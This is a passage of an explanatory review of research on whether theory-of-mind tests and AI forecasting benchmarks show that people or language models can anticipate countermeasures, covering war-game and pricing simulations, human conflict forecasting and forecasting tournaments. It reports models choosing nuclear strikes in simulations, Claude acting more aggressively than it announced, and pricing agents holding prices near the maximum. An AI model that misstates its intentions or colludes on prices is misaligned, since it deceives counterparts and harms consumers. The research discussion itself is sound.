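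All six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first, though they were given no news that might have warranted the change. They may have predicted that crises would get worse, or the second-round menus may have included harsher options.

It's also unclear how much agreement we should expect. Only one group of students made each decision, and the study doesn't report how often two groups playing the same country would make the same choice. If they would agree only 55% of the time, Gemini's 54% is about as good as possible. Real ministers might also choose differently from students, and the students' choices are not correct answers.

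The models' explanations mostly appealed to stability, de-escalation and cooperation, with little openly adversarial reasoning. Solopova and colleagues warn that this may limit how well the models can stand in for governments that think in terms of power. But the chat version of GPT-5.2 was among the most cooperative in its explanations, and GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's games with a deadline. So the bigger problem may be that models' behaviour depends heavily on the rules and wording of the exercise, rather than that they are too peaceful.

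### Competing on price

A simulated market is more relevant to the supermarket chain's planners than a simulated nuclear crisis. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices in a market where two or more firms sell the same product and every customer buys from the cheapest. Firms that tie for the lowest price share the customers.

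A firm that considers only the current round should always charge slightly less than its rival. If both firms do this, the price falls until it is barely above cost. A firm that thinks ahead may decide not to undercut, because it expects the rival to retaliate. The game is therefore a simple test of whether an agent anticipates a countermeasure to its own price cut.

Bichler and colleagues compared two main ways of using the models:

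- The full-history agent sets one price in every period. It sees a list of past periods, including the rival's prices.
- The summary agent sees only a summary of its own results. Every 25 periods, it gives probabilities for a range of prices, from which a program then draws.

When full-history agents played each other, prices stayed high and consumers got only 15% of the gains from trade. Among summary agents, prices fell close to cost and consumers got 95%.

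The models also wrote notes on their plans and insights. In the full-history set-up, 94% of the notes referred to the opponent, compared with 34% in the summary set-up. Most of this difference came from the information the models received. In further tests with full histories and visible rival prices, the share was 96–99%, whether the model gave a single price or probabilities. With summaries and hidden rival prices, it was 3–6%.

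These shares are an upper limit on how often the models considered a rival's response, because the category also includes remarks about holding a high price as an anchor or returning to it after a price war. But some notes do contain a conditional forecast, in which the agent predicts that a lower price would be profitable now but that the rival would cut its own price later, and so decides against cutting its price. Bichler and colleagues warn that such notes may not reflect the computation behind a decision, so it is necessary to look at what the agents did.

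### Foresight or adjustment?

The price paths suggest that much of the agents' restraint came from experience. In one run, a full-history agent competed with a version of the summary agent that could see rival prices and chose a price every period. Prices were low and volatile for about 45 periods before both agents moved to the highest price allowed. In a market of four full-history agents, early attempts to raise the price failed, and all four held the maximum only from period 74. An agent that foresaw the price war would presumably have avoided it from the start. But each agent also had to find out whether the others would cooperate, and an agent that expects retaliation may still have to fight if its rivals don't expect it.

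The evidence is clearer against a simpler opponent, a program that raised its price by one step whenever it sold something and lowered it by one step whenever it didn't. From period 3, the full-history agent charged the same price as the program in every period, and both reached the maximum in period 21. Copying the program's last price would have left the agent one step behind, so it must have predicted each increase. It could have done this by continuing the visible trend, without considering how its own price affected the program.

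The same type of agent did badly against a learning program that kept its price one or two steps below the agent's. The agent lost most of its customers but held its high price for about 200 periods before giving up, probably longer than a human shop manager would have. By the end of 300 periods, the program had earned 71% of the profits.

Summary agents made good profits with little sign of foresight. Against four standard learning programs, they earned 71–72% of the profits on average over 2,000 periods, with ten runs against each program. Bichler and colleagues imitated them with a short rule that does not model the opponent. It mostly keeps its previous prices, favours those that have recently been profitable, and occasionally tries slightly higher ones. In simulations, the rule's final prices were within 0.02 of the agents' on average, on a scale where the maximum price is 0.36, which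 was closer than any other rule they tried.

The agents that talked most about their opponents didn't necessarily earn the most either. In the run that settled at the maximum price, the full-history agent stayed there for the last 100 periods. The other agent matched it two thirds of the time and otherwise undercut it by one step, which gave it about two thirds of the profit. When the other agent couldn't see its rival's prices, its share was even higher, at 71%.

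It is hard to say whether the full-history agent was naive or wise, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. It kept a third of a very large joint profit, and a price war might have left it with almost nothing. The researchers also ran each of these mixed markets only once, and in a similar pairing the other agent profited when they used a different model and let it reason first.

These results make it harder to rely on any single test score. In one set-up, the model predicted retaliation in its notes and kept prices high. In another, the same model did not consider its rival and ended up in a price war. Its theory-of-mind score, measured separately, would be the same in both cases. If the score predicts anything about countermeasures, the prediction would have to specify what information the model receives and how often it acts.

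The market is also much simpler than the coffee market. Rivals can respond only by changing their prices, which they can do immediately. There are no suppliers, and there is no competition authority to look for behavior such as two sellers keeping their prices near the maximum for months. An agent that acted to avoid an investigation would therefore only earn less.

### What the simulations leave out

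In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) searched 79,954 records for studies that evaluate AI systems on foreign-policy tasks and found 12. Five concerned real-world foreign policy, including the study by Lamparth and colleagues, and seven used games such as *Diplomacy* and *Civilization*. The search ran to April 2026, but the list doesn't include Payne's study or that of Solopova and colleagues, so the true number is higher. Governments may also have secret evaluations, but there is very little public evidence on this question.

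Pozniak and Sania give reasons why such evaluations are difficult. Foreign policy has no fixed list of moves, and negotiators can even dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules. Governments hide or misrepresent what they want. They also pursue several goals at once, such as security, economic advantage and staying in office, so people often disagree about whether a policy succeeded.

Payne's simulation replaces all of this with 30 options, one territory score and a single leader on each side. A real government in Gemini's position might have called an emergency summit, asked an ally to mediate or leaked the opponent's plans to the press. Using a single leader also builds in the rational-actor model that Allison criticised. A forecaster in this simulation never has to guess which of several officials will win an argument or whether the army will carry out the order as intended, and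 only the accidents reflect such problems.

Pozniak and Sania argue that multiple-choice exercises can still be useful, as long as researchers treat them as tests of a limited task and not of diplomatic judgement as a whole. One task they propose is spotting signs of escalation, scored by how well the stated probabilities match events and by the number of false alarms. They also recommend comparing the model alone, people alone, and people working with the model.

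### Can models stand in for people?

Models are attractive substitutes for human players because they are cheap, always available and able to repeat the same crisis a hundred times, but the results so far call for caution. No model in Payne's tournament made even a symbolic concession, though governments do so constantly. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, whereas no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, but also that the human record may be too short to show how people would behave under enough pressure. In either case, a forecaster that learned from these opponents would predict far more nuclear strikes than governments have carried out.

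Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, found that models were similarly ready to attack in a much simpler game. Two models repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The payoffs are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attack in place of betrayal. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war, nearly always in the first period. Allowing the models to send messages reduced this to 42.5%, while telling them that there would be exactly ten periods raised it to 100%.

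In about half of the wars in the basic version, only one side attacked. The other had just chosen peace, so an attacker that acted because it feared being attacked first had misjudged its opponent. Chupilkin warns against applying such results to states and sees these experiments as a way to explore theories.

A model might also predict other models more easily than it predicts people. Models learn from much the same texts, so one that assumes its opponent thinks as it does may often be right. Planners worry most about opponents whose experience and motives differ from their own, and the assumption would help least with them. Payne found an example of one model wrongly assuming that another thought as it did. Claude often acted more aggressively than it had announced, and GPT-5.2, which valued restraint, interpreted this as poor self-control, although it was apparently a deliberate strategy.

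Researchers could measure how much this matters by having people play some of the roles. If the models that best forecast other models also best forecast the human players, cheaper tournaments between models could replace at least some of those with people. If the order changed, a ranking like Payne's would be little help in identifying which model could foresee what Ruth's company will do. The human players would need enough at stake to take the exercise seriously. Ideally they would also have some experience of the job, because a student playing a minister is only a stand-in for a real one.

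## People who forecast their opponents

Psychologists designed theory-of-mind tests for people, and nearly every adult passes the easier ones. If the ability needed to pass them were enough to anticipate countermeasures, adults who think hard about the other side in a dispute should be good at predicting what it will do. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested this with real disputes that had already ended.

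*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) describes a 1975 conflict between Iraq and Syria. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and was filling the reservoir, which left less water for Iraq, a dry country that depends almost completely on the river. Both sides massed troops on the border, and Saudi Arabia called them to talks. Forecasters read a short account with the names changed and chose one of three outcomes: Iraq declares war, Iraq bombs the dam, or Syria releases more water. Syria released more water. Random guessing would pick the correct outcome a third of the time.

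### Standing in the other side's shoes

Negotiators are often told to put themselves in their opponent's position. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested whether this helps in nine conflicts, using 101 forecasts from 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 107 from 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour. According to *Role Thinking* (2014), a blog summary of the study, participants read about all the roles in a conflict, considered what each party would prefer, and judged how likely it was to get its way. They considered between three and six possible decisions.

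| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% |
| Role thinking by naval postgraduates | 31% |
| Role thinking by second-year students | 33% |
| Groups acting out the roles | 60% |

Together, the 208 role-thinking forecasts were right about 32% of the time, with a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 38% if we treat them as independent. The advice may therefore be useless, or it may improve on guessing by up to ten percentage points. Either way, the forecasts were far less accurate than those of the groups in the last row.

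Those groups took part in earlier experiments on the same conflicts, using a method that Green and Armstrong call simulated interaction. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, describes its use in a pay dispute at a hospital. Nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller rise than intensive care nurses and junior doctors had received. Each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each player read only their own role and then a description of the dispute. The players wore name badges and introduced themselves in character. If the two sides had no deal after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's services. The group's agreement counted as its forecast.

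Eighteen of the 22 groups arrived at the real settlement. Most groups were made up of students, but two were made up of professional negotiators, managers and mediators. Neither of those two groups had a deal after an hour and a half, but both picked the right outcome when Green asked how the talks would have ended.

Acting out a dispute also requires theory of mind, since a union negotiator has to judge what management will accept. So the results don't show that understanding people is useless. They may show that one person has trouble predicting how several parties will affect one another. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, points out that a forecaster has to predict one side's reaction to a proposal, the other side's reaction to that, and so on until the two sides reach a decision. In a role-play, each player only has to decide what to do next.

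Armstrong's examples of questions for role-players include how competitors will respond to a price cut, which is what the supermarket chain's planners want to know. A role-play would help the planners only if they believed the result. When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, the private company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of rival firms. Their behaviour in the role-play contradicted their beliefs about the market, so they ignored it. One of the company's managers later told Green that the role-play had been right and that ignoring it had hurt the company.

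### Game theorists and students

Before giving talks on this research, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people in their audiences how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 30% for students using their own judgement, 40% for students acting out the roles, and 50% for experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions. The table shows the actual results for eight conflicts.

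| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over subsidies | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A telephone company's bid for another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
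| Managers of a steel company, over new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee and her manager, over her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria, over water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses and management, over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The 23 game theorists made 101 forecasts and did no better than the students, who made 354. A working paper, Green (2004), had put the students' accuracy at 32%. Game theorists with less than five years in the field were right 38% of the time, compared with 29% for those with more experience. Game theorists who spent longer on a forecast were no more accurate.

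The study may be better evidence about game theorists than about game theory, because nothing suggests that they built formal models of the conflicts. For the 2002 study, Green asked them how they had made each forecast. Five economics students rated how far the answers applied game theory, and the average was only 2.2 out of 10. The game theorists were also unpaid volunteers. Green wrote to 558 addresses and got usable forecasts from 21 people. Another 95 declined, 72 of them because they were too busy. If people are more likely to volunteer when they expect to do well, relying on volunteers should have helped the game theorists' results.

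### Did the researchers pick surprising conflicts?

Armstrong concedes that researchers who choose past events may prefer interesting ones, whose outcomes would surprise experts. The table gives some reason to suspect this. In the first three conflicts, which come from Armstrong's earlier research, students were right 11% of the time on average. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so something in these cases must have misled them.

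In the other five conflicts, which Green added, students averaged 43% and game theorists 38%, compared with 30% for guessing. The claim that hard thinking is no better than guessing therefore depends heavily on three old cases. Role-players averaged 66% in Green's five conflicts, so their advantage doesn't depend on the old cases. Green also found that role-play reduced the error rate by about the same proportion in the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest (49%) as in the four they found hardest (45%).

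Green admits that eight conflicts are still a small sample. If role-players and game theorists were equally good, the role-players would have only a (1/2)^8, or about 0.4%, chance of coming out ahead in all eight. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result, but these eight conflicts may not be representative of conflicts in general.

Green left one conflict out of his 2002 study. In it, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. It was the only case in which game theorists beat the role-players, by 84% to 76%. Armstrong had argued for excluding it because the consumers on the other side took no part, so there was no interaction to simulate. Adding it to the table would raise the game theorists' average to 37% and leave the students at 31% and the role-players at 63%. The exclusion makes the game theorists look somewhat worse than they were, but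 it doesn't change the order of the three groups.

Forecasters who recognise a dispute can remember how it ended instead of predicting it, so Green changed names and excluded anyone who identified the real case. Nobody recognised any of the three conflicts he added in 2005. In the earlier study, one game theorist recognised the artists' protest. One role-player recognised the steel company but didn't remember the decision or tell her group what she knew.

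The list of answers is a more serious problem. In most cases, Green and Armstrong wrote it after the conflict was over, so forecasters never had to come up with the real outcome themselves. The options also didn't always fit what happened. Green had five people read about the real outcome and rate each option's usefulness as a forecast from 0 to 10. In three of the eight conflicts, including the one over water, most raters gave no option a 10. The methods ranked in the same order on this measure, with role-players averaging 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and options picked at random 4.1.

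*Role Thinking* objects that the 2011 study compared individuals who thought about the roles with groups who acted them out. Groups might forecast better even without acting out roles. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, partly answers this, because working together didn't seem to make forecasters more accurate when they weren't acting out roles.

Erev, Roth and colleagues, and Goodwin separately, replied to the 2002 study in the journal that published it, suggesting that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. Green responded in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that the criticisms didn't threaten his conclusion. He later added the three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. Game theorists did better on these, at 39%, but role-players reached 63%. This was a fair test of the objection, though not an independent replication.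 In 2005, Green could find no comparison of the methods in real conflicts other than his own and Armstrong's.

Role-play may also lose its advantage when many parties are involved. Students at Washington and Lee University have long staged mock conventions to predict which candidate an American party will nominate for president. In the 12 elections for which Armstrong could compare the conventions with opinion polls, each method was right eight times. A price cut that draws in a rival, several suppliers and a competition authority involves more parties than a pay dispute, but far fewer than a convention.

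Structured analogies, a method that takes less effort, also did fairly well. Forecasters list similar past conflicts and base their predictions on how those ended. In Green's thesis, forecasters who used this method were right 45% of the time, well above the figures for role thinking. The method relies more on knowledge of history than on imagining anyone's point of view.

### Taking a perspective and getting one

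Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective mistaking*, found a similar failure when people had to understand only one other person, so the complexity of conflicts may not fully explain why role thinking fails. In 25 experiments, they tested whether telling people to take somebody's perspective makes them better at judging what that person thinks or feels. Participants judged emotions from faces and postures, tried to tell fake smiles from real ones and lies from the truth, and predicted their spouses' preferences and opinions.

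Most people whom the researchers asked beforehand expected the instruction to help. It didn't consistently improve accuracy, and overall, if anything, it made people slightly less accurate, though sometimes more confident. The instruction made people rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. In the final experiment, people became more accurate when they talked to the other person, but not when they only imagined that person's perspective.

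Eyal and colleagues conclude that understanding someone better requires new information. That fits the experiment with conversations, but it can't fully explain why role-play works. The students who played the nurses' union had never met the real union, so the "managers" learned nothing new about the actual people by talking to them. They did learn what tends to happen when people with these interests and this much time negotiate. A forecaster can evidently lack information about how a situation develops as well as about the people in it.

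Eyal and colleagues, like Green and Armstrong, varied the instructions people received rather than their theory-of-mind ability, so their results don't show whether people with better theory of mind forecast better. Most adults probably think about the other side's point of view anyway, so telling them to do so may add little. To find out whether the ability matters, researchers have to measure it and compare the forecasts of people who have more of it with those of people who have less.

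### Children in games and traders in markets

In *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes*, Fe, Gill and Prowse (2022) measured theory of mind and general cognitive ability separately in more than 700 children, then had them play several strategic games. Both abilities predicted how the children played, as measured by the level-k model, so theory of mind was not simply a stand-in for general cognitive ability. Older children also took account of what they were told about their opponent's cognitive ability. This is an early form of the skill that matters in the beauty contest, where the best guess depends on how far the others reason.

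The clearest evidence comes from a gift-exchange game played by children, in which one player can give something to another, who then decides what to give back. A generous gift means more if the giver chose it freely. Theory of mind and age strongly predicted whether children responded to the giver's intentions, while cognitive ability had no influence. A validation study of language models should look for the same pattern, in which a theory-of-mind test predicts a social skill that an intelligence test doesn't.

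In *Exploring the Nature of "Trader Intuition"*, Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts (2010) studied how well people predict market prices, a skill closer to commercial forecasting. Some of their experimental markets included a few insiders who knew something about an asset's true value. Other traders can often infer part of what insiders know from orders and prices, and brain scans of people watching such markets suggested that they used theory of mind to do this. The researchers then gave a new group two theory-of-mind tests, one using photographs of eyes and the other moving shapes. People who scored higher on these tests were better at predicting price changes when insiders were present. Scores on mathematical problems didn't reliably correlate with this skill.

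This control is narrower than a full intelligence test, and the study had only a few dozen participants. In a sample of 40, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so small studies that find a significant link tend to overestimate it. Even at 0.31, the test score would account for only about 10% of the variance in predictions.

These studies support a link between theory of mind and strategic skill, but their tasks differ greatly from the coffee market. The children played against other children under fixed rules. The traders predicted price movements that followed almost immediately, and they didn't have to foresee how a market would respond to their own actions. Green's conflicts are more realistic, but he and Armstrong didn't give their forecasters theory-of-mind tests. A study that did so, and also measured forecasters' intelligence and knowledge of the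 kind of dispute, would fill much of the gap.

### Tests that barely agree

Any such study would have to choose a theory-of-mind test, and the tests are less interchangeable than their shared name suggests. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave several theory-of-mind tasks to preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults. Scores on the different tasks hardly correlated at any age. Scores varied widely on every task, so the correlations weren't weak simply because everyone got everything right.

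This limits what a single test can predict. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.1 only because both measure one underlying ability equally well. Each test then correlates with that ability at √0.1, or about 0.32. Even if success at anticipating countermeasures depended on this ability alone, neither test could correlate with that success at more than about 0.32.

A particular test could still predict better than this if it also measured something else that forecasters need. The eyes and shapes tests may have predicted success in markets because both involve reading visual patterns quickly, which is also how the participants followed the market. The finding that "theory of mind" predicts skill in markets comes from those two tests, and might not hold for a written false-belief task.

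Unreliable scores may also explain some of the low correlations, and scores on longer tests might correlate more strongly. Until researchers have such tests, they can't assume that a high score on one existing task is a good predictor of scores on the others.

### From people to language models

Passing these tests isn't enough to predict what an opponent will do, and this is the lesson that carries over best to AI systems. The forecasters in Green's studies could presumably have said where Sally would look for her sandwich, yet they predicted the first three conflicts in the table worse than chance. Companies or journalists who report that a model has reached human-level theory of mind are comparing it with people who are often poor at foreseeing an opponent's actions.

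Instructions may affect models and people differently. Reminding GPT-4o of what a character didn't know raised its behaviour score on SimpleToM by about 33 points, while telling people to take another's perspective barely helped them. One likely reason is that people already consider what others know, whereas the model often didn't until reminded. Another is that in SimpleToM, one fact about one person settles the answer. In the Euphrates dispute, someone who knew exactly what both governments believed would still have had to work out how the talks would go. A prompt that helps a model with the mouldy crisps may therefore do little to improve its forecasts of a price war.

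The correlations found in children and traders apply less well to AI models. A correlation depends on why scores differ within the population studied. Children's scores partly reflect how far their social understanding has developed, and a child hasn't read thousands of false-belief stories along with their answers. Models' scores also reflect size, training data and sensitivity to wording. A test could therefore predict strategic skill in people but not in models, or the reverse.

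The tests may also agree with one another more in models than in people, simply because general capability affects all of a model's scores.

Green and Armstrong's method is easier to apply to AI models than their results are. Researchers could ask one model to think through all the roles in a conflict, then compare its forecasts with the decisions that several copies reach when each plays a single role. If acting out the roles doubled accuracy in models too, testing a single model would badly underestimate what a system of several copies could foresee. But copies of one model may agree too readily or share blind spots, so some groups should mix different models or include people.

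Researchers can't reuse the old conflicts for this, even with the names changed, because Green's articles describe the disputes and how several of them ended, and a model may well have been trained on those articles. The new conflicts would have to be undecided when the models make their forecasts. This would also prevent anyone from choosing cases for their surprising outcomes or writing the list of answers with the real outcome in mind.

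## Forecasts of real decisions, and systems in use

Several organisations already ask AI systems to forecast future events. Most of the questions are unrelated to countermeasures, but some are about what governments, central banks and companies will decide.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

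### Catching up with the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark with dataset questions and market questions. It generates the dataset questions automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes the market questions from forecasting platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their probability. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected parity for November 2026.

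Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus show a similar trend. From January to April 2026, Metaculus compared a team of bots with ten professional forecasters, also working as a team, on 99 questions. On a scale where 0 means equal accuracy, the bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individual bots were weaker than the team's score suggests, since nine of the ten professionals beat every one of them.

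On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. The article notes that entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the cup covers only about four months.

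*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly working alone, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

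A criticism that matters more for countermeasures is that, on market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's own estimate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 entries, found that 442 did significantly worse than the estimate they had seen. After a correction for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better. ForecastBench also runs some basic models with and without the estimate. On an index where always answering 50% earns 50 points, they scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Copying the estimate would have scored 70.9.

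These basic models lack the research tools of a system like Cassi AI's, so their results don't show that the best systems would do as badly without a market to consult. But the supermarket chain's planners have no such market, because nobody is taking bets on how Ruth's company will respond to a price cut that the chain hasn't announced.

On SimpleToM, a theory-of-mind test, o1-preview predicted behaviour much better than its successor, o1. Yet Metaculus's own bot with o1-preview came sixth in the forecasting tournament at the end of 2024, while its bot with o1 won the next one. The model with the better SimpleToM score was therefore probably the worse forecaster. This is weak evidence because the two bots, despite having similar prompts, faced different questions and rivals.

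### Governments, central banks and firms

The published results mostly don't separate institutional decisions from other events. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before mid-March, which is a company's decision, and how many cars Tesla would deliver, which depends heavily on its customers. The September cup included a question on whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Such a restriction would be a countermeasure to the industry's expansion, but a forecaster's score on that question is averaged with scores on questions about oil prices and a virus outbreak. Metaculus's spring questions also covered law, but Metaculus gives no separate results for court decisions.

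Metaculus also scored each question format separately, and the bots did worst on multiple-choice questions (−5.02), perhaps the format most like choosing among an opponent's possible responses. But there were only nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus advises readers not to give such comparisons much credence.

Good Judgment summarises a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The system was about as accurate as the market and, by its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, though this is the firm's account of its own product.

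The most detailed evidence on governments comes from the United Nations Security Council. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses draft resolutions and votes from 1994 to 2024. In one task, the model reads a draft and, as one of the 15 members, votes for it, votes against it or abstains. In another, it predicts whether the Council will adopt the draft. Adoption requires nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member.

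Diplomats rarely disagree in these records. Of 17,430 votes, only 16 were against and 391 were abstentions. A rule that always predicts a vote in favour would be right about 98% of the time, while GPT-4o was right 92% of the time on the portion that Liang and colleagues used for testing. The rule would never foresee any opposition, though. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct answers across the possible outcomes. The rule would score 33%, and GPT-4o scored 68%. (The study's main text swaps the scores for the two tasks, but its appendix appears to have them the right way round.)

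GPT-4o did better at predicting adoption, with a balanced accuracy of 82%. It identified 66% of the drafts that failed, and 71% of those it expected to fail did so. This is a modest success at foreseeing resistance from governments. But the drafts were already final, so the test doesn't measure whether GPT-4o can predict how votes would change if the sponsors revised the text, for example by softening a paragraph on sanctions. A diplomat trying to avoid a veto would need that prediction.

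### Cases the model may remember

GPT-4o's training data may also have covered many of these votes, so Liang and colleagues compared its results on votes held before and after October 2023, when the data ended.

| GPT-4o's task | Measure | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes of single countries | Accuracy | 92.4% | 90.7% |
| Votes of single countries | Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 52.8% |
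| Adoption of the draft | Accuracy | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| Adoption of the draft | Balanced accuracy | 81.6% | 82.8% |

The fall in balanced accuracy on votes suggests that some earlier answers were remembered, but it could be due to chance. Liang and colleagues put half of the rarest outcomes in the test set, which would be about eight votes against. If two of those came after the cutoff, getting one more of them wrong would lower balanced accuracy by 17 percentage points. The adoption results hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring. But telling GPT-4o the date of each draft raised the share of failed drafts it identified from 66% to 81%. The date may have given it useful political context or helped it recall the event.

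Researchers can't solve this problem by telling a model to forget. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models questions from Metaculus and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. Across the nine models, this instruction closed only 48% of the gap in performance between events from before and after the models' training cutoffs. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because events such as elections get so much coverage.

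A model can look like a better forecaster than it is if its training data contains the answers. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204 (lower is better), but DeepSeek's training data ran later and probably contained many of the answers. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, at 0.21 compared with 0.23.

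*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes other ways old cases can leak their outcomes. If a company closes down, journalists stop writing about it, so researchers who build questions from later news will write fewer about that company. The existence of a question then reveals that the company survived. Even with a date limit, search engines can also return pages whose emphasis gives away the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis from Metaculus, reports that a system scored 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters, but the system was tested on two rounds of questions that had already resolved.

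In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) replaced every name in a timeline of real events and shifted all the dates so that a model couldn't recall the outcome. They scored probabilities and timing separately and found that a model could be good at one and poor at the other. A planner needs both, because a correctly predicted complaint to the competition authority does little damage if it comes a year later than expected. But replacing the names also removes knowledge that a real forecaster should use, such as how this authority has treated similar cases.

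Live questions, which ForecastBench uses, avoid these problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that a model can't have learned an outcome that doesn't exist yet. But researchers have to wait for the outcomes before they can score the forecasts.

### Forecasts that depend on an action

A model could answer all of these questions very well and still be poor at anticipating countermeasures. The Federal Reserve sets the same interest rate whatever the forecaster says, but the chain's planners need forecasts of how people would respond to each plan they might choose.

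Suppose a model assigns a 70% chance that Ruth's company will retaliate if the chain cuts its coffee price by 10%. If the chain cuts the price and Ruth's company retaliates, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If Ruth's company doesn't retaliate, it is 0.49. If the chain never cuts the price, the forecast is void and has no score. Prediction markets have the same difficulty and refund the bets when the condition isn't met, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains.

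The forecasts that do get scored aren't a random sample either, because people tend to take actions that they expect to draw a mild response. This may be one reason so few drafts fail at the Security Council. Sponsors consult the other members privately before a vote, and presumably drop or rewrite some of the drafts that would provoke a veto.

Such selection can give a good score to a forecaster who would mislead new planners. Suppose Ruth's company is short of cash half of the time, and retaliates against 20% of price cuts when it is and 90% when it isn't. If the chain cuts prices only when it has learned that Ruth's company is short of cash, retaliation will follow 20% of the cuts. A forecaster who always says 20% will have an average Brier score of 0.16, while one who always says 55%, the average over both situations, will score 0.28, which is worse. But if new planners trust the first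 forecaster and cut prices without checking the company's finances, they will face retaliation 55% of the time.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of correct forecast. Roughly, observationally correct forecasts match what happens when people choose an action themselves, and counterfactually correct forecasts match what would happen if somebody imposed it. The paper proves that under an ordinary strict scoring rule, such as the Brier score, only observationally correct forecasts get the best expected score. The forecaster with the best score therefore may not know what would happen after an action that people normally avoid.

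AI systems also seem to have had trouble with conditional questions themselves. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute, who were preparing a new benchmark, thought AI systems had probably not caught up with top superforecasters on such questions. Forecasting companies already sell conditional forecasts as a feature.

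One proposed remedy is to have a model forecast many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no variables give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. A planner could then compare cases that differ only in the action. The comparison will still mislead if nobody thought to include an important variable, such as the rival's cash reserves.

Simulated games make it possible to score forecasts about actions that nobody took in the original game. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) copied saved games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. They changed one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and continued the game to see what followed. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score, where lower is better, hardly moved when the researchers added conditional wording without a real change (0.165, compared with 0.169).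 It rose to 0.360 when they switched a civilisation to a republic. Lee and colleagues infer that the model was responding to more than the phrasing, but 0.360 appears to be worse than the score for always answering 50%. The researchers call these tests demonstrations and warn that the skill may not carry over to human-like opponents who adapt, because the computer players follow fixed rules.

Forecasting habits that help in tournaments may also mislead a planner. Metaculus tells its bots, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for most questions, but a large price cut disturbs the status quo, and a model that always predicts little change will underestimate the response to it.

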